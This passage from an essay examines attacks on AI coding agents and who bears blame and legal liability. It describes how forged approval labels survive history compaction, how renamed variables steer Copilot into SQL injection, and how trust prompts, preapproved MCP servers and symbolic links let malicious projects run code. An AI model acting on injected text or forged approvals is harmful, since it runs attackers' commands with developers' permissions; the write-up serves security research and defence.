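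Agent-Sentry does not cover attacks that change only the agent's text, so it offers no protection when an assistant suggests insecure code in a chat panel and the developer copies it.

### How compaction can forge a user's approval

Source labels are useful only if they stay attached to the data they describe. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that CaMeL's markers disappear once a value enters the model's conversation, for instance through a summary. Coding agents summarise their history whenever they compact it, and some lose even the distinction between the user's messages and everything else.

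*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested this on nine coding harnesses in October. Dabirsiaghi works for Pixee, a security vendor with a commercial interest in such findings, but he has published his code and data.

A harness normally stores each message with its role in a separate field. To prepare the history for summarising, five of the nine harnesses flattened it into one string, with plain-text labels showing who wrote each part. They didn't neutralise fake labels inside files or web pages, so an attacker's text could pass for a user message, and the summary would record it as the user's instruction.

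Dabirsiaghi planted a forged approval for running a command, and tested each harness 15 times across three models:

| How the harness passed on the history | Harness | Forged approvals recorded as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened into plain text | pi, opencode, Aider | 100% each |
| Flattened into plain text | OpenHands | 93% |
| Flattened into plain text | Cline | 87% |
| Roles kept as data | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0% each |

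In a separate test with pi, summaries attributed the attacker's words to the user 87% of the time with the imitation label and 6% of the time without it.

Dabirsiaghi staged much of the setup. He used the harnesses' real summary prompts and reproduced how they passed on the history, but he wrote the conversations himself and started the summaries directly. In most tests of what happened next, his own simple agent read the summary and could run commands without approval.

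He ran the complete attack only on pi, with a short session and a changed setting so that compaction would work. At first, the agent refused to run the attacker's command. After compaction, it ran the command in three of six sessions, compared with none of five when the page contained no forged approval. The numbers are small, but they show the attack can work in a real product.

In the staged tests, a forged approval in the summary led the agent to run the command in five of five attempts with a short history, but in only two of five with a history of about 263,000 tokens. A genuine approval from the user produced the same results, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the agent detected the forgery.

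For an investigator, a forged approval is worse than a missing record. If only the summary survives, the developer appears to have approved the command. The original messages would show that the approval came from a web page, which is a good reason to keep them after compaction.

A harness can fix the flaw with ordinary programming, either by keeping roles as data or by neutralising imitation labels before it flattens the history. Dabirsiaghi also tested a check in code that compares what the summary attributes to the user with the user's real messages. It caught 77% of the forgeries and wrongly marked 2% of legitimate content as having no known author. Nobody has tried an attack designed to evade the check, but he expects that one written in the user's style would probably succeed. He reported the flaw to the maintainers of all five affected harnesses.

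Here, the harness had lost the roles before the summarising model received anything, so no improvement to the model could reliably recover which text was data and which was instructions. This differs from the common description of prompt injection as a model's failure to tell the two apart. A harness that loses the roles is also unlikely to preserve finer details, such as who wrote each file.

### The case for tracking and separating origins

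Štorek and colleagues suggest two defences that depend on knowing where each piece of context came from. The first is to log the sources and the model's responses, so that an investigator can trace a bad answer back to the poisoned file. They recommend adapting methods from intrusion detection and cite Inam and colleagues' survey.

They also doubt that this is practical yet. They say it would take prohibitive amounts of storage and computing, especially for logs that cover several versions of a model. That seems too pessimistic about storage, because pointers to committed files take little space. In intrusion research, Inam and colleagues found that filtering logs and then compressing them reduced their size by a factor of 185. But heavy filtering made it harder to detect unusual activity, and a filter that discards routine events might discard a harmless-looking rename.

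Their other concern, that vendors retire old models, is harder to answer. A complete log would still show which files were in the prompt, but without the model it couldn't show which file caused the flaw.

The second defence is to process context from each origin separately, so that one person's code can't affect how the model handles another's. Štorek and colleagues think this needs major advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because nobody can yet reliably separate the influence of different sources on an answer.

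Strict isolation doesn't require such advances. The quarantined model in FIDES already reads untrusted text separately and can return only a short answer in a fixed format. But a coding tool needs much more than a short answer. To write a function that fits the project, the model has to see the function names the developer's colleagues use and how their code works, and a renamed variable in that code could affect the model. Isolation would be more realistic for web pages and issues, where the tool may need only a version number or an error message.

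### When the poisoned file comes from a colleague

Labels do little to prevent an attack by a trusted colleague. The attacker in Štorek and colleagues' threat model can commit code, so a tool that trusts the team's repository would trust the poisoned file too. FIDES would then let the file influence any action, and Agent-Sentry would not count reading it as an untrusted retrieval.

A team could label all its colleagues' code as untrusted, but then nearly everything the model wrote would be untrusted. Or it could trust code only after a second person had reviewed it. Review might catch a planted vulnerability, but a sensible-looking rename would probably pass.

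More detailed labels could still help after the attack. Instead of "trusted", a label could name the commit that last changed each line, and the label on the model's output would combine them all:

$$O_{\text{output}} = O_1 \cup O_2 \cup \dots \cup O_n$$

Suppose the prompt contained code from 30 commits by eight people. The output's label would list all 30 commits, but being listed would not be evidence against any of their authors. The investigator could start with those commits instead of the project's whole history, and if a single commit caused the flaw, bisection would find it in about five rounds. In the Copilot demonstration, the list would include the commit that renamed `USE_RAW_QUERIES`.

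Labeling lines would miss a commit that only deleted something. If an attacker removed an example of safe code that the model would otherwise have copied, there would be no line left to label. The investigator would have to compare the files in the prompt with their earlier versions to notice the deletion.

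## Who can fairly be blamed

Finding the cause of a flaw doesn't settle who is to blame for it. Suppose a team still has the prompt, and rerunning it shows that a colleague's renamed variable led the model to write code with an SQL injection flaw. The colleague may have been tidying up, and the developer who committed the code may have had no realistic chance of noticing.

*It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) considers a simpler case in which a model writes a division by zero, a developer skims the change and approves it, and the error stops a student from enrolling on a course. The model produced the faulty expression, and approving it doesn't make the developer its author. Who should have caught the error and who must now get the student enrolled are separate questions that may have different answers.

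Poisoned context also raises the question of who caused the model to write the code. In the Copilot demonstration, the attacker's renaming caused the flaw, the model wrote it, and the victim would have committed it. None of these facts is enough to make someone fairly open to blame.

### Conditions for blame

Philosophers disagree about the details, but it is usually fair to blame someone for a harm only if four things are true. The person contributed to the harm by acting or failing to act. They knew what might happen or should have foreseen it. They had enough control to act differently without an unreasonable burden. They also had a duty to do so. Camargo proposes a similar test, which requires a relevant contribution, a duty that applies, and evidence connecting the two.

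Most of these conditions come in degrees, so blame does too. One person's blame also doesn't reduce another's. If two guards both fall asleep, each can be fully to blame for a theft. Proving that a vendor behaved badly therefore wouldn't clear a careless developer.

The model is not a candidate. Chacón Sartori (2025), in *Architectures of Error*, argues that it lacks intentions and understanding, so responsibility has to rest with the people who build, supply and use it. In the renaming case, the conditions apply to them roughly like this:

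| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | Control | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Renamed the variable to cause a flaw | Knew the likely effect | Could have left the code alone | Not to harm others |
| Developer | Accepted and committed the code | Didn't know about the attack, but might have noticed the flaw | Could read, test or reject the code | To check their own commits |
| Reviewer | Approved the change | Saw the code but not the prompt | Could question or block the change | Depends on what the team asks of reviewers |
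| Employer | Chose the tool and set the pace of work | Could read published warnings | Could change permissions, review rules and deadlines | To give staff safe tools and enough time |
| Tool vendor | Built the harness that added the renamed variable to the prompt | Knew how the tool gathers context | Could show, restrict or record the context | To make the product reasonably safe |
| Model provider | Trained the model that wrote the flaw | Could test how small changes in context affect the code | Could improve the model, but couldn't see who wrote its context | To test for known weaknesses and disclose them |

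The attacker is clearly to blame, because they intend the model to write the flaw and the developer to accept it, even if they can't be certain that either will happen. The developer's mistake doesn't excuse the attacker, because it is part of the attacker's plan.

Štorek and colleagues claim that their attack shifts the blame to the victim. It does shift suspicion, because the victim's name is on the vulnerable commit, and that suspicion can get an innocent person fired. But the attacker remains just as responsible. A victim who checked the code with reasonable care is blameless whatever the log shows, and a careless victim shares the blame without reducing the attacker's part.

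How much blame a reviewer deserves depends a lot on the team's customs. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes review as a long-standing way to distribute responsibility within a team. If a team expects reviewers to look for security flaws, a reviewer who approves a change without reading it has failed in a duty, but one who reads it carefully and overlooks a missing check has probably done nothing wrong.

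An employer can often reduce the risk for all its staff at once. For example, it can centrally configure Claude Code to stop projects from starting their own MCP servers without asking. Alex Polyakov, chief technology officer of the security company Adversa AI, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that his company hasn't often seen employers configure this securely. An employer that pushes staff to use agents quickly and doesn't secure such settings deserves more blame than a developer who follows its instructions.

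The vendor and the model provider are sometimes the same company, as with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. When they differ, the provider has less control over this problem because it receives a prompt that someone else assembled. It is more open to blame if it knew about a weakness and overstated how reliable the model was.

### The argument that the developer is responsible

Many programmers would start with the person whose name is on the commit. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

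1. A developer who commits code vouches for it, whoever or whatever wrote it.
2. Vouching for code brings a duty to check it with reasonable care.
3. Reasonable care would have revealed the flaw.
4. The developer didn't take that care.
5. Someone who could have met such a duty, and has no good excuse, is fairly blamed for the harm that follows.

Developers mostly seem to accept that committing code means vouching for it. Camargo cites a study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which the 30 participants felt that code was less their own when AI had contributed more, but their willingness to be accountable for production systems changed much less.

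One objection is that a commit may no longer involve much of a decision. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, found that agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases. The developer can hardly vouch for each line as its author would. But they chose to work this way, and their colleagues still need someone to answer for the change. It seems reasonable to hold, as Chacón Sartori does, that people may not be fully responsible for an unforeseen failure inside the model, but are responsible for how they test and integrate its code. On this view, a developer who commits code promises that they have checked it reasonably, but doesn't guarantee that it has no flaws.

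The harder question is whether reasonable checking would have revealed the flaw.

### Can developers spot a bad suggestion?

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with 30 professional developers. The researchers poisoned a model's training data rather than its context, but the developer faced the same problem, a tool that suggested working code with a security flaw. Ten developers used a tool that wrote whole snippets, ten used one that completed code as they typed, and ten worked without an AI tool. The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, search a database, and look up a web domain's address.

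| Flaw in the finished code | Snippet tool | Completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% | 50% | 20% |

The SQL result makes it harder to blame the tool, because nine of the ten developers without AI help wrote an injectable query, and the tenth said they had made theirs secure by accident. For the other flaws, the poisoned suggestions seem to have made a large difference.

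People without the tool wrote safer code because they started from safer material, not necessarily because they were more vigilant. In the domain task, eight of them avoided command injection because Python's default setting is safe and they never thought about changing it. Several avoided weak encryption because they had found a web page with a good example.

Security expertise didn't help much. Twelve of the 30 developers worked in cybersecurity, and none of the eight among them who had an AI tool used a secure encryption key. Most knew about the issues in general but said they had concentrated on getting the code to work in the time available. The percentages are rough because each group had only ten people and the tasks were unrelated to their jobs, and the study predates agents.

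A more recent study found a similar pattern without an attacker. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them do a coding task with Gemini CLI. Only two caught a security problem that the task didn't mention. One saw that a profile-editing feature took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained.

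The paper mainly reports that none of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt, although one passage says 12 of the 14 didn't. Either figure is striking because they had just discussed security in an interview. Years of experience didn't predict who would catch a problem. Bappy and colleagues attribute the pattern to the tools' design and to how companies adopt them, rather than to carelessness. That may excuse individuals too readily, since asking the AI about remaining concerns takes a few seconds. One participant also said he wouldn't have been satisfied with the same result at work.

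A reviewer may not catch what the author misses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often a person other than the author formally reviewed a pull request in open-source AI research projects on GitHub. The rate was about 80% for pull requests without detected AI use and typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. For people operating fleets of agents, it fell below 30%. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had also fallen, to 36% of the early-2024 rate for pull requests with AI use and 46% for those without it. This suggests that each line got less attention, though it doesn't prove that reviewers were less careful.

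AI reviewers don't clearly solve this either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor issues, but they didn't find additional severe ones or save time.

None of these studies used poisoned context. They also measure what developers usually do, while the argument depends on what they could have done. Still, skipping security checks can be careless even if most developers do it, at least when the flaws are well known. A developer who commits a query with a visitor's text pasted into it has missed something that most introductions to web security cover, and is open to some blame even if an attacker caused the flaw.

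The reply is much weaker when the flaw is a missing check. In one of Štorek and colleagues' experiments, the altered code left out a single dot before a domain name. If nearly every competent developer would miss that, then reasonable care wouldn't have revealed it and the reply fails. The developer also isn't to blame for missing the attack itself, because the renaming was harmless on its own and they may never have seen the file it was in.

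### The argument that the vendor is responsible

Someone who finds the case against the developer too harsh will probably point to the company that built the tool:

1. The vendor's tool mixed text from different people into the prompt without showing the developer what it had added.
2. The vendor could foresee that someone would exploit this.
3. The vendor could have reduced the risk more cheaply than anyone else.
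4. A company that creates a foreseeable risk for its users has a duty to take cheap precautions against it.
5. The vendor didn't take them.

The evidence for the mixing is good, since none of the assistants that Štorek and colleagues surveyed let users see what context it had gathered. Newer tools give users more control, so this part of the argument is strongest for harm that happened in 2025. A vendor could answer that developers want automatic context gathering and that its documentation describes the feature. But a developer can know that a tool reads project files without knowing which ones shaped a particular answer.

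Whether a vendor could have foreseen an attack depends on when it happened and how precisely the vendor had to foresee it. GitHub couldn't have been expected to know that dropping "USE_" from a variable name would make Copilot write an unsafe query. After the researchers reported the problem, GitHub fixed it, as a responsible company should. By the end of 2025, however, vendors had that research and the NCSC's public warning about prompt injection. A vendor whose tool caused harm in late 2026 couldn't plausibly say that the general danger was unknown.

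For renaming attacks, the weakest part of the argument is the claim that the vendor could easily prevent them, because no known defence reliably stops them without making the tool much less useful. The claim is stronger for instructions hidden in issues filed by strangers, where the vendor can at least limit what the agent may do.

A vendor can be to blame if an innocent person can't clear their name because the vendor kept no records, even though it may not be to blame for the flaw itself. This claim is strongest for records of what went into each prompt, which are easy to keep.

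A more general objection is that the fact that a company could prevent a harm most cheaply is a good reason to make it pay for prevention, but doesn't show that it did anything wrong. A passer-by who could fix a stranger's brakes more cheaply than the stranger could isn't to blame just for not doing so. The vendor does have a duty to prevent harm, because it built the product and profits from it. If prevention is also cheap, the vendor can't claim that it would have been too burdensome.

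Oh and colleagues' results indirectly support this argument. If developers write safe code mainly when their starting material is safe, the company that selects that material has a lot of influence over whether the code is safe.

### TrustFall and the meaning of "trust this folder"

A vendor's most direct defence is that the user agreed to the risk. Agreement excuses the vendor only if the user understood the risk, or could reasonably be expected to. Three disputes from 2026 test this.

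Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on May 7, concerns the prompt that a coding agent shows when someone opens an unfamiliar folder. A malicious project can define an MCP server and include a setting that approves it in advance. When the developer accepts the folder, the server starts as an ordinary program with all the developer's permissions. It can read stored login keys and files from other projects before the model does anything.

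Claude Code's prompt reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and states that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". Yes is preselected. Before version 2.1, the prompt included a warning that the project's MCP configuration could run code, and an option to open the folder with MCP switched off. Gemini CLI's prompt lists the MCP servers by name, Cursor's has a general warning about MCP, and Copilot's doesn't mention MCP.

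Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic treats the trust prompt as the security boundary for all of a project's configuration. In that view, anyone who accepts the prompt consents to the configuration, so the boundary is working as designed when a program starts afterwards. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that the prompt doesn't tell people what they are accepting.

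These positions are compatible, because Anthropic is deciding what counts as a vulnerability and Adversa AI is asking whether users gave informed consent. On blame, Adversa AI has the better case. The prompt does mention executing files, and a developer who says they trust a stranger's project has taken some risk. But the word "here" in the prompt suggests that the risk stays inside the folder, which it doesn't. The prompt could also have been clearer with almost no effort, as the earlier wording shows.

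Adversa AI also sees an inconsistency in Claude Code's warnings. If a project tries to switch off permission checks, the user gets a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected, but a project that starts its own programs triggers no such warning. Anthropic answers that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the extra warning is an added layer of defence on one of them. That distinction may be sound engineering, but users can't learn about it from the prompt.

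In an automated build, Claude Code doesn't show the prompt, so the developer whose name is on the project may not have agreed to anything. The decision belongs to whoever set up the build.

### Approvals that outlast what the user approved

The security company Mindgard found in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that once a user has trusted a folder, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI don't ask again when its configuration changes. A developer might approve a harmless project in January and download a colleague's update in July. If the update replaces the command that starts an MCP server, the new command runs the next time the developer opens the agent.

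Mindgard reported this to the three vendors in February 2026, and each closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability:

| Vendor | How it closed the report | Its reasoning, as Mindgard describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Informative" | Trusting a workspace includes trusting its later contents, and users should rely on pull requests and code review |
| OpenAI | "Informational / P5" | The user had already trusted the repository, and asking again after changes could cause approval fatigue |
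| Google | "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior" | The tool is designed to attach trust to the folder |

Anthropic's reasoning relies heavily on code review. Mindgard objects that a reviewer could easily miss one changed word in a configuration file among forty others, especially if they don't know that the word starts a program. The falling review rates strengthen this objection.

OpenAI is right that people stop reading prompts when there are too many, but Mindgard points out that this kind of configuration rarely changes, so an extra prompt would be rare too. Cursor fixed a similar flaw in 2025 within 13 days of learning about it, and VS Code asks for confirmation when an MCP server's configuration changes. Codex already calculates a fingerprint of the configuration, which it could use to detect changes.

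It is hard to see how the developer's approval in January could cover a change made in July by someone who joined the project after that approval. People do sometimes give open-ended consent, for instance when they let a bank take variable payments. They can be held to it because the form makes clear that the consent is open-ended, and Mindgard complains that the trust prompt doesn't.

### GhostApproval: when the prompt is wrong

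In TrustFall, the prompt leaves out information, but in *GhostApproval*, the agent does something other than what the developer approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes the demonstration, which Wiz, a cloud security company, published on July 7. A malicious project contains a symbolic link, which is a file that silently redirects to another location, and gives it an innocent name such as `project_settings.json`. When the developer approves a change to that file, the agent writes to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. In the worst case, this lets the attacker run their own code.

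Wiz found the flaw in Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. A developer who approved an edit to one file did not consent to a change in another, so the approval can't excuse the vendor. Reading the approval prompt carefully wouldn't have helped the developer. The vendors can't easily call the problem unforeseeable, because attackers have used symbolic links to get around security checks since the early days of Unix.

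### What an approval is worth as evidence

Even when a permission prompt is accurate, approving it is weak evidence that the person understood it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they were probably less careful than they reported.

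Some approval requests don't give even a careful user enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt wasn't informative enough. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in that script.

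Anthropic has published figures that weaken its own reliance on user consent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In the company's test, according to a summary on the website Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

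Anthropic used these results to justify letting the classifier make most of the decisions, so it had an interest in the comparison. But an independent experiment on people without a software background showed a similar pattern (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Among participants who set their own standing rules, the simulated agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request, and users had explicitly approved 133 of them.

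With automatic approval, some of the responsibility should also move from the developer to the vendor. When a developer clicks "approve" on a dangerous command, the vendor can at least say that a person made the decision. But if the vendor's classifier lets through one of the 116 commands it missed in the test, the developer made no decision about that command. The developer may be to blame for leaving the feature on in a risky project, but the vendor now controls each action.

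### The same renaming by accident

Now suppose nobody attacked the project. A colleague thinks `USE_RAW_QUERIES` is a clumsy name and shortens it to `RAW_QUERIES`. Copilot then writes the same vulnerable search feature, and the same developer commits it. This is plausible because innocent renames can sometimes break a model's answers too.

A colleague who unknowingly contributes exactly the same text as an attacker isn't to blame, because they had no reason to expect the result and no duty to test every name against every model. The two cases differ only in what the person knew and intended, so investigators can't use records of the code or the prompt to distinguish them.

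The developer's and vendor's positions, by contrast, don't change. The developer saw the same suggestion and had the same opportunity to check it, so an attacker's involvement doesn't by itself excuse any carelessness in accepting it. The vendor's tool responded to a harmless edit by writing unsafe code, which is easier to recognize as a product defect when there is no attacker.

There may also be nobody to blame, even for an accident that causes serious harm, if the flaw was hard to spot and the vendor had taken the available precautions. Investigators under pressure to name a culprit should keep that possibility open.

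### The innocent contributor

In the next case, an attacker finds out that the shorter name causes a flaw and opens a polite issue pointing out that the old name doesn't follow the project's style guide. A new volunteer renames the variable and signs the commit with their own key. The vulnerable code appears a week later.

A careful investigator tests the commits and traces the flaw to the volunteer's. Restoring the old name removes the flaw in ten runs out of ten. The signature is genuine, and the volunteer admits making the change. All of this evidence is accurate, but the volunteer is innocent. Even an error-free tracing method would have identified the same person.

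A project that bans anyone whose commit caused a flaw would give attackers a way to remove contributors they dislike. It would also miss an attacker who only suggested the change. The investigator needs separate evidence of what each person knew. The issue that suggested the new name is a useful lead because it shows where the idea came from, but its author might be innocent too, since people often suggest tidier names.

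The volunteer isn't to blame under the principle that whoever commits code vouches for it. They vouched, correctly, that the renaming left the program's behaviour unchanged. It would be unreasonable to read their commit as a promise about what a language model might later do with the name.

### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands" in government. When many officials contribute to a policy, it is hard to find one who is responsible for even a plainly bad result. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) applies the idea to a team in which an agent writes a confident but misleading security report and a trusting developer approves it. Poisoned context involves even more people, because the prompt may contain code from dozens of authors.

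Someone can still be responsible when a prompt has many contributors. Most people whose text is in the prompt did nothing wrong, so few people usually meet all the conditions for blame. The practical difficulty is finding out who knew what. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) points out that a later reader may find an approval or a merge in the records and still not know whether anyone checked the code.

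The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in 2004, which he called the responsibility gap. If a machine learns from experience, its maker may be unable to predict its behaviour and its user unable to control it, in which case blaming either would be unfair. The accidental renaming comes closest to this, since nobody could have predicted that particular answer.

The responsibility gap is narrower than it first appears. A vendor can foresee that some answers will be bad, even if it can't foresee which ones, and it can decide how much the agent may do without a check. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, whose 2021 paper Camargo cites, distinguish several responsibility gaps, including gaps in blame and in the duty to explain what happened. A developer who isn't to blame may still owe their team an honest account and some help with the repair.

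Blaming one person too quickly risks creating what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation, despite having had little control over what it did. Her 2019 paper discusses the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, two cases in which public accounts focused heavily on the operators' errors.

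The developer who accepts a poisoned suggestion fits this description well. Their name is on the commit and they clicked the approval, but the harness didn't show them what had shaped the code. Several proposals for safer AI coding would make the description fit even better. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, for example, would leave the final decision to merge with human reviewers and tie each of the AI's classifications to the person who authorised its use. That makes it easy to name someone, but whether that person deserves the blame depends on whether they also had time to check the code, could see what the model had read, and had the authority to refuse the change.

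## Who is legally liable

Liability depends on who is suing whom, what kind of loss the claimant suffered and what the claimant can prove. A company can owe compensation for harm that was barely its fault, or may owe nothing despite being careless because its contract excludes the loss.

Suppose a company sells a phone app in which people store receipts and invoices. An attacker renames a variable in the app's source code, and the company's coding tool then suggests a search feature with an SQL injection flaw. A developer accepts the suggestion, a reviewer misses the flaw, and the company releases it. Months later, a thief uses the flaw to copy customers' bank details and erase their records. The thief takes money from the account of one customer, a retired teacher, who also pays a specialist to reconstruct her household records. Another customer, a bakery, loses a year's invoices and can't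 collect everything it is owed.

Both customers could sue the attacker and the thief, but would have to find them first. Suing the developer is rarely worthwhile, because employers generally have to pay for mistakes their employees make at work. More realistically, the customers could sue the company, the company could sue the vendor of its coding tool, and the customers could perhaps sue that vendor directly.

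### What the vendors' contracts exclude

The company's claim against the vendor depends first on their contract. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, supplies suggestions "as is" under its standard agreement for businesses, the *Master Services Agreement*, with no warranty that they are secure or free of harmful code. The customer is responsible for evaluating the risks of using them.

Anysphere warrants that the service will work substantially as its documentation describes, and that Anysphere will make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent malicious code from reaching customers through it. A query open to injection is a mistake in otherwise ordinary code, so the second warranty probably doesn't cover it. That warranty is more likely to cover a suggestion that imports an attacker's package, although Anysphere promises only reasonable efforts.

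Even if the company proved a breach, the agreement rules out damages for indirect losses and for lost data, revenue or profits. It caps any other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For 50 developers at an assumed price of $40 a month each, the cap would be $24,000. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but the exclusion of lost data and profits has no such exception. Both limits apply only as far as the law permits.

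The agreement also makes the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of its "Customer Data", which includes any code that its users transmit to the service. Anysphere could therefore argue that the customer was responsible for the renamed variable. The customer could answer that Cursor selected and sent the file. If the customer had switched on automatic execution, it would also have accepted all the risks of running the generated code, including security vulnerabilities.

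Customers have two years to bring a claim under state law and one year under federal law, counted from the event rather than from when they discover it. Because poisoned code may go unnoticed for a long time, these deadlines could pass before customers know they have a claim.

Individual users get less protection. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, they use suggestions at their sole risk, and Anysphere's liability is capped at the greater of six months' fees or $100. GitHub's *Terms of Service*, in force since April 27, 2026, do not guarantee that Copilot's output is free of vulnerabilities, and they require users to review and test it before use.

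GitHub's terms also require the user to indemnify GitHub, which means covering its costs if someone else sues. This includes claims over output that the user builds into a product. If an independent developer had made the receipts app under these terms and the bakery had sued GitHub, the developer might have had to pay for GitHub's defence.

| Terms | Security of the output | Limits on damages | Indemnity for the user |
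|---|---|---|---|
| Anysphere, businesses | No warranty | 12 months' fees, with exceptions; nothing for lost data, revenue or profits | Intellectual property claims only |
| Anysphere, individuals | No warranty | Six months' fees or $100; nothing for indirect losses | None |
| GitHub, individuals | No guarantee | Nothing for lost data or profits, or for indirect losses | None; the user indemnifies GitHub |

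### Indemnities for copyright but not for security

Vendors often advertise that they will defend business customers against lawsuits over the tool's output. Anysphere's indemnity covers only claims that the service or a suggestion infringes intellectual property. The clause on outputs in OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, also concerns intellectual property and applies to API customers. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, describes Anthropic's indemnity in the same way. None of these clauses would help the company in this case, because its customers are complaining about lost data and money, not copied code.

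Copilot's position is harder to work out because several contracts may apply. GitHub's *Customer Terms* treat customers who buy from GitHub separately from those who buy through Microsoft, and keep an older set of Copilot terms for licences bought before March 5, 2026. Under a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Third Party Claims Defense Applies to Copilot*, any defence against third-party claims in the customer's main agreement also applies to Copilot's suggestions. The main agreement therefore determines which claims are covered, and such provisions usually concern intellectual property.

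GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) extended indemnity to preview features and their outputs, without the usual cap. However, removing the cap doesn't help with a type of claim the indemnity never covered.

One explanation for the gap is that vendors can't predict how customers will use their products. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that AI providers don't want to take on risks they can't quantify, and that contracts are a good way to divide such risks once the law has made everyone's starting rights clear. The standard terms leave nearly all the security risk with the customer. A large company might negotiate better terms, but the teacher and the bakery can't, because they have no contract with the vendor.

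### The teacher's claim under EU law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives the teacher a much stronger claim against the company. It applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even if it took reasonable care. The teacher has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and an app that lets a stranger erase its records through the search box should easily meet that definition. She doesn't have to prove how the flaw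 got there or that an AI tool wrote it.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The teacher can therefore recover the cost of reconstructing her records, unless she could have restored them from a free backup. The money taken from her account is harder to recover, because purely economic loss alone doesn't trigger liability. The bakery can't claim because it is a business and its invoices are professional data.

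The copied bank details fall more naturally under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles individuals to compensation when an organisation's breach of it causes them financial or other harm. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation must prove its security measures were appropriate. So the company would have to explain why nobody had tested a new search feature for SQL injection.

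Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer owes the victim full compensation even if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The company therefore couldn't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker or the thief. A court may reduce the amount if the victim was also at fault, for example by ignoring an important update. The app's terms can't limit what the company owes the teacher.

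The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If the poisoned file came from a volunteer project, the volunteers wouldn't be liable, but a company that built the file into a paid app would be. Publishing the source code doesn't by itself exempt a vendor that supplies a coding tool as part of its business.

### Suing the tool vendor directly

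The teacher doesn't need a contract with the tool vendor to claim under the directive, but she would have to prove that the coding tool was defective and caused her loss. Her claim would have to be about the tool because the function it suggested probably isn't a product. The directive's introductory text treats mere source code as information.

The vendor could argue that people expect coding tools to make mistakes, and that the developer could have rejected the suggestion. Where national law allows this defence, it could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence is more plausible for the particular name that caused the flaw than for renaming attacks in general, which Štorek and colleagues described in 2025.

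The directive's rules on evidence would help her most, because she has never seen the prompt. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it has. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the tool was defective. If she shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume them too. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

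If the company and the vendor were both liable, the teacher could claim the full amount from either. If the company paid, it could try to recover a share from the vendor, but their contract might limit that share, because the ban on such limits protects only the injured person.

The bakery can't use any of this. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The bakery therefore has to rely on its contract with the company and on national law, which varies by country.

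### The Cyber Resilience Act

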